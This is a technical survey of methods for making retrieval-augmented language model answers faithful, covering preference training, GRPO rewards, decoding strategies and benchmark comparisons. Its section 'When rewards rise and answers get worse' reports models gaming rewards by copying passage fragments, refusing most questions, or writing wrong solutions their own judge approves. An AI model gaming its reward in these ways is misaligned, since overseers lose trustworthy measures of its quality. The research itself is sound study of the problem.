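A fixed set of preference pairs goes out of date during training because the worse outputs show mistakes the model made at the start. Once the model stops making those mistakes, it can learn little more from the pairs. A developer can have the improved model write new pairs for every round, as GenDiE does. The alternative is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model keeps writing new answers, a *reward* function scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

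Both approaches keep the training data close to the model's current behavior, but they also make scoring errors more harmful. If the scorer wrongly gives high scores to a certain kind of sentence, the model will write more sentences of that kind, and the next batch of data will contain more of them.

### REFO: new pairs in every round

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, renew the pairs without using any human answers. Each of their five rounds starts with 1,000 questions and passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, and goes through these steps:

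1. The model answers each question twice, once with the passage and once without. The answer written with the passage is the better output.
2. HHEM, the small checker from Vectara, scores both answers for support. REFO keeps the pair only if the better answer leads by a set margin, which rises from 0.2 in the first round to 0.4 in the third.
3. DPO trains the model on these pairs, starting with those that have the largest margins.
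4. The new model and its predecessor both answer the questions with the passage. The new model's answer is now the better output. The checker filters the pairs again, with a margin that rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and DPO trains on them.
5. REFO does step 4 up to twice per round, stopping early if a test score no longer improves. The best version starts the next round.

Step 4 can find mistakes that hiding the passage can't produce, because both models read the passage. In one example, the question is how to copy pictures from a computer to an SD card. The older model's answer leaves out the passage's first instruction, to turn off the camera and remove the card, but the newer model's answer includes it.

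If the newer model has become worse on a question, though, REFO discards the pair instead of reversing it, so that step does not correct the decline.

In a second version, Att-REFO, the pairs have different weights. Wang and colleagues had noticed that the lookback ratio, which compares attention to the supplied text with attention to the answer so far, rose after training. Att-REFO therefore multiplies $\beta$ in the DPO loss by

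$$\left(\frac{LR_w}{\overline{LR}}\right)^{k}$$

Here $LR_w$ is the average lookback ratio of the better answer, $\overline{LR}$ is the average over the dataset, and $k$ is 3 for Llama and Mistral and 7 for Qwen. If the better answer's ratio is 10% above average, the factor is 1.33 with $k = 3$ and 1.95 with $k = 7$. A larger factor gives the pair more influence early in training. The ratio also depends on the lengths of the passage and the answer, so part of the weighting may be unrelated to faithfulness.

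### What REFO improved

The table shows how often the answer contained the expected one, in percent, for each unmodified model and after plain REFO:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (altered names) | 73.5 → 90.1 | 79.4 → 84.8 | 67.8 → 87.8 |
| NQ-Open (unaltered passages) | 80.2 → 92.0 | 82.3 → 86.7 | 79.1 → 91.9 |
| ConFiQA, one altered fact | 81.9 → 93.4 | 82.7 → 89.1 | 74.0 → 91.3 |
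| ConFiQA, every fact altered | 33.7 → 74.0 | 40.2 → 43.2 | 27.8 → 69.8 |

The gains are large for Llama and Mistral and modest for Qwen. Wang and colleagues describe their starting model as already fine-tuned for faithfulness, so some of the improvement may come from that earlier step. Scores on FollowBench, a test of following instructions, stayed the same or rose slightly.

The tests provide little evidence about long answers. An answer passes if it contains the expected name or phrase, whatever else it contains. ELI5, the only test with long answers, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, which doesn't show whether the passage supports the answer.

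Wang and colleagues also tested the method without the comparison between the new and previous models, and found that Llama and Mistral improved more slowly and reached lower final scores. When they removed the checker as well and trained on every pair, progress was slower and less stable for Llama and Qwen.

Mistral did not benefit from the checker. Wang and colleagues suggest that its answers were poorer to begin with, so the margins left too few pairs to train on. Anyone using such a filter should count the surviving pairs and lower the margin if there are too few.

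The attention weighting sped up training in the early rounds, but the final results were no better overall. Across seven short-answer tests and three models, Att-REFO beat plain REFO in 10 of 21 comparisons.

### Group relative policy optimization

REFO reduces each comparison to a better and a worse answer. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, uses the scores themselves. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and the reward function gives each a number $R_i$. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

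$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The model learns only from the best and worst answers. If all four had the same reward, it would learn nothing from that question.

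GRPO normally limits how much the model changes. *Clipping* removes the benefit of changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one update. A penalty called the *KL term* grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference copy. DPO similarly discourages a model from moving far from its reference.

### CTRL-RAG: rewarding reliance on a document

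In CTRL-RAG, Tan and colleagues use GRPO with evidential contribution as the reward, after applying their cut-off of 1 and their correction for length.

An answer can rely heavily on a document and still be wrong, so the full method also checks correctness. It rescales the rewards within each group to run from 0 to 1, then sets the reward to 0 for any answer that doesn't contain the known correct answer. Because of the rescaling, a correct answer with the lowest contribution in its group also gets 0.

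The method requires labels showing which documents support the answer. Tan and colleagues took their questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where people have already marked the supporting documents. A company with unlabeled files would have to mark the supporting documents itself.

The models had already had supervised fine-tuning before this training began, and were tested with and without written reasoning before the answer. Each cell of the table gives the average accuracy on seven tests, followed by the accuracy on one of them, PRGB, which uses placeholders to stop models from answering from memory.

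| Reward | Qwen3 8B, reasoning | Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | Qwen3 30B, reasoning | Qwen3 30B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 81.6 / 84.7 | 72.0 / 74.1 | 80.3 / 84.5 | 77.6 / 73.8 |
| Correctness | 83.6 / 86.7 | 77.0 / 76.6 | 83.1 / 85.9 | 80.0 / 76.7 |
| Evidential contribution | 83.8 / 88.1 | 79.7 / 76.6 | 85.0 / 89.5 | 82.3 / 78.7 |
| Both, multiplied | 85.0 / 89.4 | 80.4 / 77.6 | 84.9 / 88.9 | 83.1 / 79.3 |

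Rewarding correctness alone produced a good part of the gain. Adding evidential contribution raised the average by another 1.4 to 3.4 points. In the table, evidential contribution and correctness tied at 76.6 on PRGB for the 8B model without reasoning, which contradicts Tan and colleagues' claim that their reward beat the alternatives by more than 3 points in every PRGB comparison.

Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them also seems to make little difference. In a separate experiment, multiplying gave an average of 83.8 on the six tests other than PRGB and adding gave 83.4, as calculated from the detailed results. On PRGB, adding did slightly better (80.0 against 79.3).

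All of these tests measure accuracy, so they don't show how many unsupported sentences remain. A model may also be able to raise its reward by adding citations, even if the cited documents don't support its sentences. When the model cited a supporting document by number, that number earned a high reward, probably because it is hard to predict without seeing the documents.

Tan and colleagues had to remove the KL term because training collapsed within 20 steps at each of the four strengths they tried, with falling rewards and garbled or repetitive text. They attribute the collapse to a conflict between the reward, which changes the model's probabilities, and the KL term, which penalizes those changes. The cause is probably more specific to their setup, since every reward conflicts with a KL term in this way and other projects have used one of similar strength without collapsing.

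### CANOE: short questions with checkable answers

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CANOE, a method for training models on both short answers and paragraphs. It uses questions with short answers because a program can check a one-word answer but not a paragraph. CANOE starts from facts in Wikidata, such as Super Mario's country of origin. GPT-4o writes a passage and a question for each fact, and the fact supplies the answer, so nobody has to label anything.

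The training set has 10,000 questions. Half have passages with altered facts, so a model that relies on memory gets them wrong. Of the rest, 2,000 have passages that state the answer directly, 2,000 require combining up to four facts, and 1,000 have the relevant passage mixed in with others.

For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short one. GRPO adds up three rewards, each worth 0 or 1:

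- The short answer matches the known one.
- The same model can give the right short answer when it sees the long answer in place of the passage.
- The output has the required format.

The second reward scores a long answer without a checker, but it tests only whether the answer contains the key fact, not whether the passage supports the rest. "Super Mario originated from Japan" earns the full reward, and would probably still earn it if the model added an invented sentence about sales figures.

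Even so, the gains carried over to longer outputs. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which the checker MiniCheck found support for every statement, before and after training:

| Model | XSum (summaries) | WikiLarge (simplified text) | CLAPNQ (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 → 74.4 | 77.1 → 84.4 | 58.5 → 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4 → 72.4 | 57.8 → 86.1 | 61.2 → 65.2 |
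| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2 → 75.7 | 82.3 → 91.1 | 63.4 → 68.4 |

The gains on CLAPNQ, the test closest to answering questions from retrieved documents, were only 4 to 6 points. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, because the trained models reasoned before answering, as they had in training, while the untrained models received ordinary prompts for each task.

Si and colleagues emphasize that their models beat GPT-4o on average over 11 tests. But on long outputs, GPT-4o scored higher than the 8B model on all three tests and higher than the 14B model on two.

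Supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions lowered all three long-output scores for both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so the data alone weren't enough. GRPO with only the short-answer reward did even worse. The model trained this way wrote "Comedy clubs" when asked to summarize an article about a struggling comedy club. GPT-4o gave its answers on the long tasks an average quality score of 23.5, compared with 79.7 for CANOE. The long-answer reward therefore seems essential, even though it is a crude measure of faithfulness.

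### A reward from attention heads

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, tried a reward based on activity inside the model. Their system divides the work among three versions of one model, which rewrite the question, choose the documents and write the answer. All three receive the same reward:

$$R = F_1 - 0.08\,H$$

Here $F_1$ measures the overlap with a reference answer, and $H$ is an estimated risk of hallucination between 0 and 1. A small network computes $H$ from the *norms* of selected attention heads (the sizes of their outputs), whereas the lookback ratio measures where heads attend. Jia and colleagues trained the network on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, then kept it fixed. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and compared each reward with a running average instead of with the other rewards in a group.

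On RAGTruth, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer contained an unsupported claim. The table compares the method with ordinary retrieval and with MMOA-RAG, a similar three-part system that rewards only overlap with the reference:

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | MMOA-RAG | With attention reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 51.3% | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.4% | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.3% | 31.0% | 27.7% |

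The hallucination rates are clearly lower, but the study doesn't establish that the attention signal is responsible. Jia and colleagues reported correctness without the signal, but not the hallucination rate. They also shuffled the risk scores among answers, so that each answer received a penalty meant for another. On RAGTruth, $F_1$ was 44.4 without the signal, 46.2 with shuffled scores and 47.9 with the real ones, so about half of the gain appeared even when the penalties were unrelated to the answers.

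The network also learned to recognize whether an answer is true, which is different from whether the documents support it. In one example, the documents don't include how a Russian grand duke's wife died. The model answered "not mentioned" and received a high risk score. That answer is correct when the model is supposed to use only the supplied text, but this reward discourages it.

### When rewards rise and answers get worse

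Training can raise a reward in ways the developer didn't intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The most obvious reward for faithfulness is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker accepts. Pham and colleagues show why it encourages copying. If the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of the model's own, and a share $\rho$ of all sentences are copied, then the reward is

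$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Suppose the checker accepts 98% of copied sentences and 90% of those the model writes itself. Increasing the share of copied sentences from 30% to 80% raises the reward from 0.924 to 0.964, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

When they trained the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 with this reward on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, the results on ASQA were dramatic:

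| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Refusals | Known answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL term | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With plain GRPO, the model nearly maximized the reward by copying fragments. The KL term stopped the extra copying, but the model refused more often and wrote emptier sentences. With a penalty for copying, it refused most questions.

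Pham and colleagues address this by giving credit only to sentences that the passages support, that are mostly in the model's own words, and that the question alone doesn't support. They compare each sentence with all the sentences in the group's answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across five datasets, the share of sentences in Qwen's own words that were unsupported fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, and the number that were supported rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B, finding 33.2% of its sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

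This reward is flawed too, because it gives no credit for refusing. As a result, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2%, and the models answered some questions that the passages didn't cover. A text-only policy would need a separate reward for justified refusals.

Rewarding only correct answers can also reduce faithfulness. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical question answering, this kind of training raised the correctness score by 0.60 points but lowered the factual support score by 0.43. The combined quality score hid this decline because it rose from 3.42 to 3.65. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 with little effect on correctness.

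*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that, in small reasoning models, GRPO with a reward for correctness reduced hallucinations in final answers but increased them in the reasoning that led to those answers. This matters if people read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Training on the model's own judgments

When a model judges its own answers, training can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose it gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and each round of training squares the odds between them. The first answer's probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. This helps only if the first answer is right, but the model becomes equally confident either way.

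He et al., whose theory predicts this kind of sharpening, found that changing the training settings didn't prevent the eventual fall in performance. Training on small, specialized datasets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. Rewards from outside checks also worked for longer, in tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

Dataset size may matter because training on one question changes the model's answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies this effect in models that reward their own most common answer and derives a threshold for dataset size. This kind of collapse differs from the better-known "model collapse", in which successive models deteriorate because each learns from text its predecessors wrote.

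In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from its own verdicts on its solutions to reasoning problems. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Giving the judge the correct answers to only 1% of the questions prevented this collapse. Stopping training early also prevented it, but the judge was still easy to fool.

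Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and other reasoning tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to answers based on documents, though the general lesson probably does. GenDiE uses known short answers to choose its targets, REFO uses an outside checker, and CTRL-RAG uses marked documents and known answers. These outside sources of information are probably a major reason the methods stay stable, so removing them to save money is a considerable risk.

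### Signs to watch

Developers can't tell from the reward alone when it has failed, so they need other measurements on questions kept out of training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, the training reward was about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on such questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. About 88% of answers still counted as grounded. When the outputs later became extremely long, the team doubled the length limit, and training collapsed again.

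Besides correctness on held-out questions, four measurements are cheap enough to take every few hundred steps:

- Answer length. A steady fall suggests that the model is leaving out anything risky, and a steady rise suggests padding or repetition. Pham and colleagues treat a drop below 85% of the original length as a warning sign.
- Copying. A simple program can count the words that appear in runs of five or more from the passages. Pham and colleagues allow a rise of 3 percentage points.
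- Refusals. They allow the same rise here. It helps to count answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because refusals should fall for the former and not for the latter.
- Correctness without documents. A sharp drop means that the model is losing general knowledge, and a rise may mean that it is memorizing the training answers.

Accuracy without documents is most useful when reported alongside accuracy with them. During CTRL-RAG's training, accuracy without documents stayed about the same while the gap between the two grew by 6 points, so Tan and colleagues could attribute the improvement to better use of the documents rather than newly memorized facts. The final model answered 83.8% of questions correctly with documents and 27.9% without.

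## Using sentence scores while the answer is written

A developer can also make answers more faithful by changing how the system chooses words or sentences as the model writes, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. This works with a model that hasn't been trained for faithfulness, and it can add to the gains from such training.

### Amplifying the influence of the text

*Context-aware decoding* compares the model's predictions with and without the supplied text at every token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced it with this formula:

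$$P_{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{without}}\big]$$

Here $z_{\text{with}}$ and $z_{\text{without}}$ are the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens with and without the text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for summaries and 1 for passages that contradict the model's knowledge. When $\alpha$ is 1, each token's new probability is proportional to $P_{\text{with}}^2 / P_{\text{without}}$.

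In their example, a passage states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina has won, an early Llama model still answered "Two". Suppose "Two" and "Three" are the only possible tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Without the passage | With the passage | $P_{\text{with}}^2 / P_{\text{without}}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
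| Two | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The passage makes "Three" four times as likely, but greedy decoding would still choose "Two". Context-aware decoding chooses "Three", and would do so even if the third win were a misprint, because the formula uses only how much the passage changes each word's probability, not whether the passage is right.

In the first results, the 30-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on questions whose passages had swapped names and from 23.8% to 34.0% on those with unaltered passages. On unaltered passages, the accuracy of an 11-billion-weight version of FLAN-T5 fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

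Later tests by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, showed larger losses. On passages that contradict known facts, Llama 2 7B gained 19.1 points, Llama 3 8B gained 7.8 and Mistral 7B lost 6.7. On passages that don't, Llama 2 gained 3.9 points, Llama 3 lost 6.8 and Mistral lost 53.0. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the average loss of 13.6 points on passages without a conflict, but it comes almost entirely from Mistral.

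Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, first checked what each model knew, then sorted the questions by whether the text and the model were right. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the right one, under greedy decoding and then under context-aware decoding with $\alpha = 1$:

| Model | Text right, model wrong | Text wrong, model right | Both right |
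|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 21.8 | 4.5 → 0.8 | 64.8 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 → 25.8 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 86.0 → 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 70.5 | 5.3 → 0.3 | 82.8 → 25.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 66.0 | 1.8 → 0.5 | 93.8 → 72.5 |

Every score fell, even when the supplied text was right and the model was wrong, the case the method is meant for. When the text was wrong, the models already followed it almost every time under greedy decoding, so amplification could do little more harm.

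Many of the other losses come from answers that are the wrong length. After a complete answer, the model either stops or continues, and the formula exaggerates any effect the text has on which it does. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 gave the right answer, Sudan, but went on to copy the passage. Qwen stopped too early and shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores. Exact matching marks a right answer wrong if it has extra words, so it overstates the damage for Llama. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers instead, which may be why the Llama models did better in their test.

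*CoCoA* (2025) describes a fixed $\alpha$ as too strong when the text and the model agree and too weak when they conflict only subtly. Jiang and colleagues adjust the strength at each token. Their method amplifies the text only if the text makes the model more confident in its first choice, and otherwise moves back towards what the model would write without the text. When the text was wrong, the method gave the right answer 16% to 33% of the time. This behaviour suits a policy of weighing the text against the model's knowledge, but those correct answers would count as errors under a text-only policy.

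In *Grounded Decoding*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) blend the normal prediction with one made from the documents without the question. They report better factual accuracy and citations than with context-aware decoding. The blend always lies between the two predictions, so it shouldn't exaggerate the choice between stopping and continuing the way context-aware decoding does.

Amplification is therefore most promising for a model that often ignores reliable documents. A developer should compare answer lengths before and after turning it on.

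### GenDiE's sentence search

Li and colleagues, who trained GenDiE to score its own sentences, also use those scores to choose sentences as the model writes. The search keeps three partial answers. At each step, the model writes three possible next sentences for each partial answer, using beam search with a width of three within the sentence. The search ranks the nine resulting candidates by the average score of all their sentences so far and keeps the best three. It runs for at most six steps.

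Suppose the three partial answers have one sentence each. A score is an average log-probability, so numbers closer to zero are better. The figures are invented:

| Partial answer | Score so far | Scores of three next sentences | New averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | −0.16, −0.28, −0.70 | **−0.18**, **−0.24**, −0.45 |
| B | −0.30 | −0.20, −0.50, −0.60 | **−0.25**, −0.40, −0.45 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.10, −0.50, −0.80 | −0.30, −0.50, −0.65 |

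The search keeps two continuations of A and one of B, shown in bold. It drops C because its first sentence was poor, even though C has the best next sentence of all. When all the remaining answers have ended, or after the sixth step, the search returns the answer with the highest average score.

### How much comes from search

Li and colleagues tested one trained GenDiE model with three decoding methods. They also tested a model with plain supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset:

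| Model and decoding | ASQA: T5 | ASQA: AlignScore | ASQA: short answers found | ConFiQA: T5 | ConFiQA: passage's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, greedy | 57.5 | 65.3 | 41.9% | 40.7 | 34.6% |
| Fine-tuned, context-aware decoding | 66.2 | 72.1 | 42.7% | 52.8 | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned, beam search | 66.5 | 73.9 | 44.6% | 62.9 | 59.7% |
| GenDiE, greedy | 69.2 | 73.9 | 43.6% | 70.2 | 73.7% |
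| GenDiE, beam search | 79.4 | 82.3 | 43.7% | 69.3 | 81.0% |
| GenDiE, sentence search | 82.0 | 84.9 | 45.8% | 80.7 | 84.6% |

The best GenDiE system scores 19.6 points higher in AlignScore on ASQA than the fine-tuned model with greedy decoding, but less than half of that gain comes from GenDiE's training. Beam search alone raises the fine-tuned model from 65.3 to 73.9, the same score that GenDiE reaches with greedy decoding. Training and beam search each add about 8.5 points, whichever is applied first, and sentence search adds the remaining 2.6.

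Measured by the T5 checker, training accounts for a somewhat larger share of the gain. Of the 24.5 points between the first and last rows, 12 to 13 come from training, 9 to 10 from beam search and 2.6 from sentence search. For a developer who wants more faithful long answers, beam search is therefore worth trying before any training.

Beam search also helped in older work on summaries. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared beam search, greedy decoding and random sampling on two sets of news articles, using BART, a much smaller model, and four automatic measures of faithfulness. Beam search did better than greedy decoding on all four measures for one set and on three for the other. Random sampling did worst on both sets.

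Training matters more on ConFiQA, where the passages contain false facts. It raises the share of answers taken from the passage by 39 points with greedy decoding and by 21 with beam search. Beam search raises the fine-tuned model's share by 25 points but GenDiE's by only 7, so training and beam search seem to fix many of the same errors.

This is probably because search can only choose among sentences to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. If the model's stored answer is much more probable than the passage's answer, beam search will usually find the stored answer too. GenDiE's training instead lowers the probability of sentences written from memory. On ASQA, the passages rarely contradict the model's stored answers, so favoring those answers causes fewer errors. The fine-tuned model was also unusually bad at following altered passages, which left more room for training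 to improve it.

It's less clear what sentence search adds to beam search. Its largest gain, on ConFiQA, is 11 points when measured with T5 but only 2 when measured with AlignScore. The comparison is also uneven, because sentence search develops up to nine versions of the text at once and beam search only three. A beam width of nine would have been fairer. Li and colleagues also didn't try sentence search on the fine-tuned model, which would have shown whether the search depends on GenDiE's training in scoring. Both methods look for text to which the model assigns a high probability, so it isn't surprising that sentence search adds little to beam search.

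### Letting a checker guide the search

A separate entailment checker can guide the search instead of the model's own probabilities. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, published such a system in April 2026. It first selects documents that are relevant but don't repeat each other. Qwen2.5 7B then writes the answer with the help of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that explores many possible paths and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The search runs 24 rounds, each with four steps:

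1. Pick a branch, favoring those that have earned high rewards or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Extend it with up to three candidate answers, or fetch more documents.
3. Complete the answer and score it with the checker.
4. Update the average reward of every branch on the path.

The checker, a version of the language model RoBERTa, compares each sentence with each piece of evidence and estimates the probabilities that the evidence supports it, is neutral or contradicts it. For an answer with $L$ sentences, the reward is

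$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max_{e}\big[P_{\text{support}} - 0.2\,P_{\text{neutral}} - 2\,P_{\text{contradict}}\big]$$

where the maximum is over the pieces of evidence $e$. If the checker is certain of its verdicts, the iPhone answer with one supported date and two sentences of praise gets (1 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2.

The heavy penalty for contradictions has less effect than its size suggests, because the formula keeps the highest score a sentence gets from any passage. If a sentence gives the wrong release date, the passage with the right date contradicts it, for a score of −2, but an unrelated passage about sales is neutral, for a score of −0.2. The formula keeps the −0.2, so the wrong date is penalized no more than harmless praise. The penalty still has some effect, since Xu and colleagues report that a smaller one led to more hallucination.

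They tested the two parts of the system separately and averaged the results over six datasets:

| System | Exactly right answers | Citations that support their claim | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 25.8% | 52% | 15% |
| Document selection only | 34.5% | 58% | 13% |
| Tree search only | 31.2% | 82% | 6% |
| Both | 37.1% | 85% | 4% |

Document selection improved correctness more than tree search did, but tree search improved faithfulness far more. However, the same RoBERTa model guides the search and scores the citations, so the search may partly be finding answers that this model happens to score highly. Wan and colleagues saw this problem when they used one measure to choose among beam search candidates and scores on other measures often fell. They therefore combined several measures, with weights fitted to human judgments. The rise in exactly right answers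 is better evidence for tree search, because the RoBERTa model isn't used to measure correctness.

Checks during writing can also make answers less faithful. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that faithfulness was highest with the checks for hallucination and answer quality turned off. A failed check triggered a revision, and in one case the revision discarded 14 of the 15 pieces of supporting text.

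### Cost and delay

The amounts of work in this table are rough estimates from the published settings:

| Method | Work compared with greedy decoding | When the reader can see the first words |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | About twice as much | Immediately |
| Beam search, width 3 | About three times as much | Usually near the end |
| GenDiE's sentence search | Up to about nine times as much | Usually near the end |
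| Checker-guided tree search | 24 rounds of writing and checking | After the last round |

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token. The delay grows less than the amount of computation when a graphics card can process several versions of the text at once. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.50 seconds per short answer for context-aware decoding and 2.4 seconds for a variant that checks for conflicts token by token. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sentence search requires extra computation but give no timings.

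Tree search is the hardest to use in a live chat because each round builds on the previous ones. More rounds would hardly help, since increasing them from 24 to 64 and deepening the tree raised the share of supported citations only from 85% to 87%. Its advantage over context-aware decoding is that it needs only the model's text, not token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

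A developer can avoid running the search for every answer by training a model on the search's results. Wan and colleagues trained a model to reproduce summaries found by a slow search. With greedy decoding, the trained model's summaries were about as faithful as the search's and took as little as a sixth of the time to produce. After a second round of this training, its summaries were more faithful than those from the original search.

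### Short and safe sentences

Any search that maximizes an average score can favor stopping early. If an answer's first sentence scores −0.15 and a useful second one would score −0.25, adding the second lowers the average to −0.20. The checker's reward has the same weakness, because removing a sentence that scores below the average always raises the reward. The reward also gives vague but supported sentences the maximum score. An honest refusal would probably count as neutral and score −0.2, the same as invented praise.

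On ASQA, GenDiE's sentence search found more of the known short answers than greedy decoding did, and the share of questions with every short answer included rose from 18.6% to 21.5%. These results show no sign that the search omits content, but they don't measure whether the answers contain more copied text or empty sentences.

One safeguard is to use the support score only to discard sentences that fall below a minimum. The search would then choose among the rest by how much they help answer the question, so a vague sentence would not rank higher for being easy to support.

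## How far hallucination falls

Before any training for faithfulness, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer to 35.8% of ConFiQA's single-fact questions in tests by Bi and colleagues, who developed Context-DPO, and to 81.9% in tests by Wang and colleagues, who developed REFO. This 46-point gap is larger than the improvement either team got from training the model. GPT-4o's results also vary. Bi and colleagues measured an average of about 7% over the three ConFiQA sets, but Li and colleagues measured 36.0% after putting two worked examples in the prompt.

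### Why one model gets two scores

Much of the gap probably comes from different scoring rules. Wang and colleagues accept a response if it contains the passage's answer. Bi and colleagues use ConFiQA's stricter rule, which fails a response that also mentions the original answer or contains a negation.

Responses that contain both the passage's answer and the original answer are common. Bi and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, using passages with swapped names and a looser scoring rule. The passage's answer appeared in 60.7% of the responses and the original answer in 69.5%. These figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the responses contained both.

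On a similar version of Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues got 73.5% for the same model. With similar scoring, the gap between the two papers shrinks from 46 points to 13, and for Mistral 7B from 35 points to 13. This is a rough estimate because the questions differ from ConFiQA's, but it suggests that the scoring rule accounts for more than half of the gap.

Prompt wording may explain some of the rest. When Bi and colleagues added "based on the given text" to the ConFiQA questions, Qwen2 7B rose from 24.0% to 38.3% and Llama 3 fell from 35.8% to 25.7%. The REFO paper doesn't print its test prompts, so readers can't work out their exact effect.

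Improvements are no easier to compare than raw scores. Both teams measured how Context-DPO changed Llama 3's results on ConFiQA:

| Questions | Context-DPO paper | REFO paper |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, altered | 35.8% → 69.7% | 81.9% → 89.6% |
| Several facts, one altered | 30.6% → 54.6% | 54.8% → 76.7% |
| Several facts, all altered | 21.7% → 48.9% | 33.7% → 71.7% |

On single facts, the gain is 34 points in one paper and 8 in the other. When every fact is altered, the gain is 38 points in the REFO paper and 27 in the other. Both teams found that the method helps on all three sets, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how they measured it.

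### Rival methods in one experiment

Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems, because every method is tested on the same questions and scored the same way. Wang and colleagues compared REFO with SCOPE, Context-DPO, Trust-Align, DeCoRe and ChatQA. DeCoRe changes only the decoding, by contrasting the model's normal predictions with those it makes without its retrieval heads, while ChatQA fine-tunes the model for conversational question answering.

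The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The first four columns give the percentage of responses that contained the expected answer. The SQuAD passages are unaltered. The FollowBench instructions get increasingly difficult, and the score is the number of consecutive levels the model satisfies.

| Method | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, all facts altered | NQ-Swap | SQuAD | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
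| None | 81.9 | 33.7 | 73.5 | 88.2 | 2.75 |
| DeCoRe | 63.9 | 51.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 | 2.65 |
| ChatQA | 70.4 | 56.8 | 67.7 | 88.5 | 1.09 |
| Trust-Align | 50.9 | 0.2 | 75.6 | 50.9 | 0.06 |
| Context-DPO | 89.6 | 71.7 | 82.8 | 89.9 | 2.65 |
| SCOPE | 82.5 | 63.8 | 76.7 | 68.8 | 0.16 |
| REFO | 93.4 | 74.0 | 90.1 | 93.3 | 2.81 |

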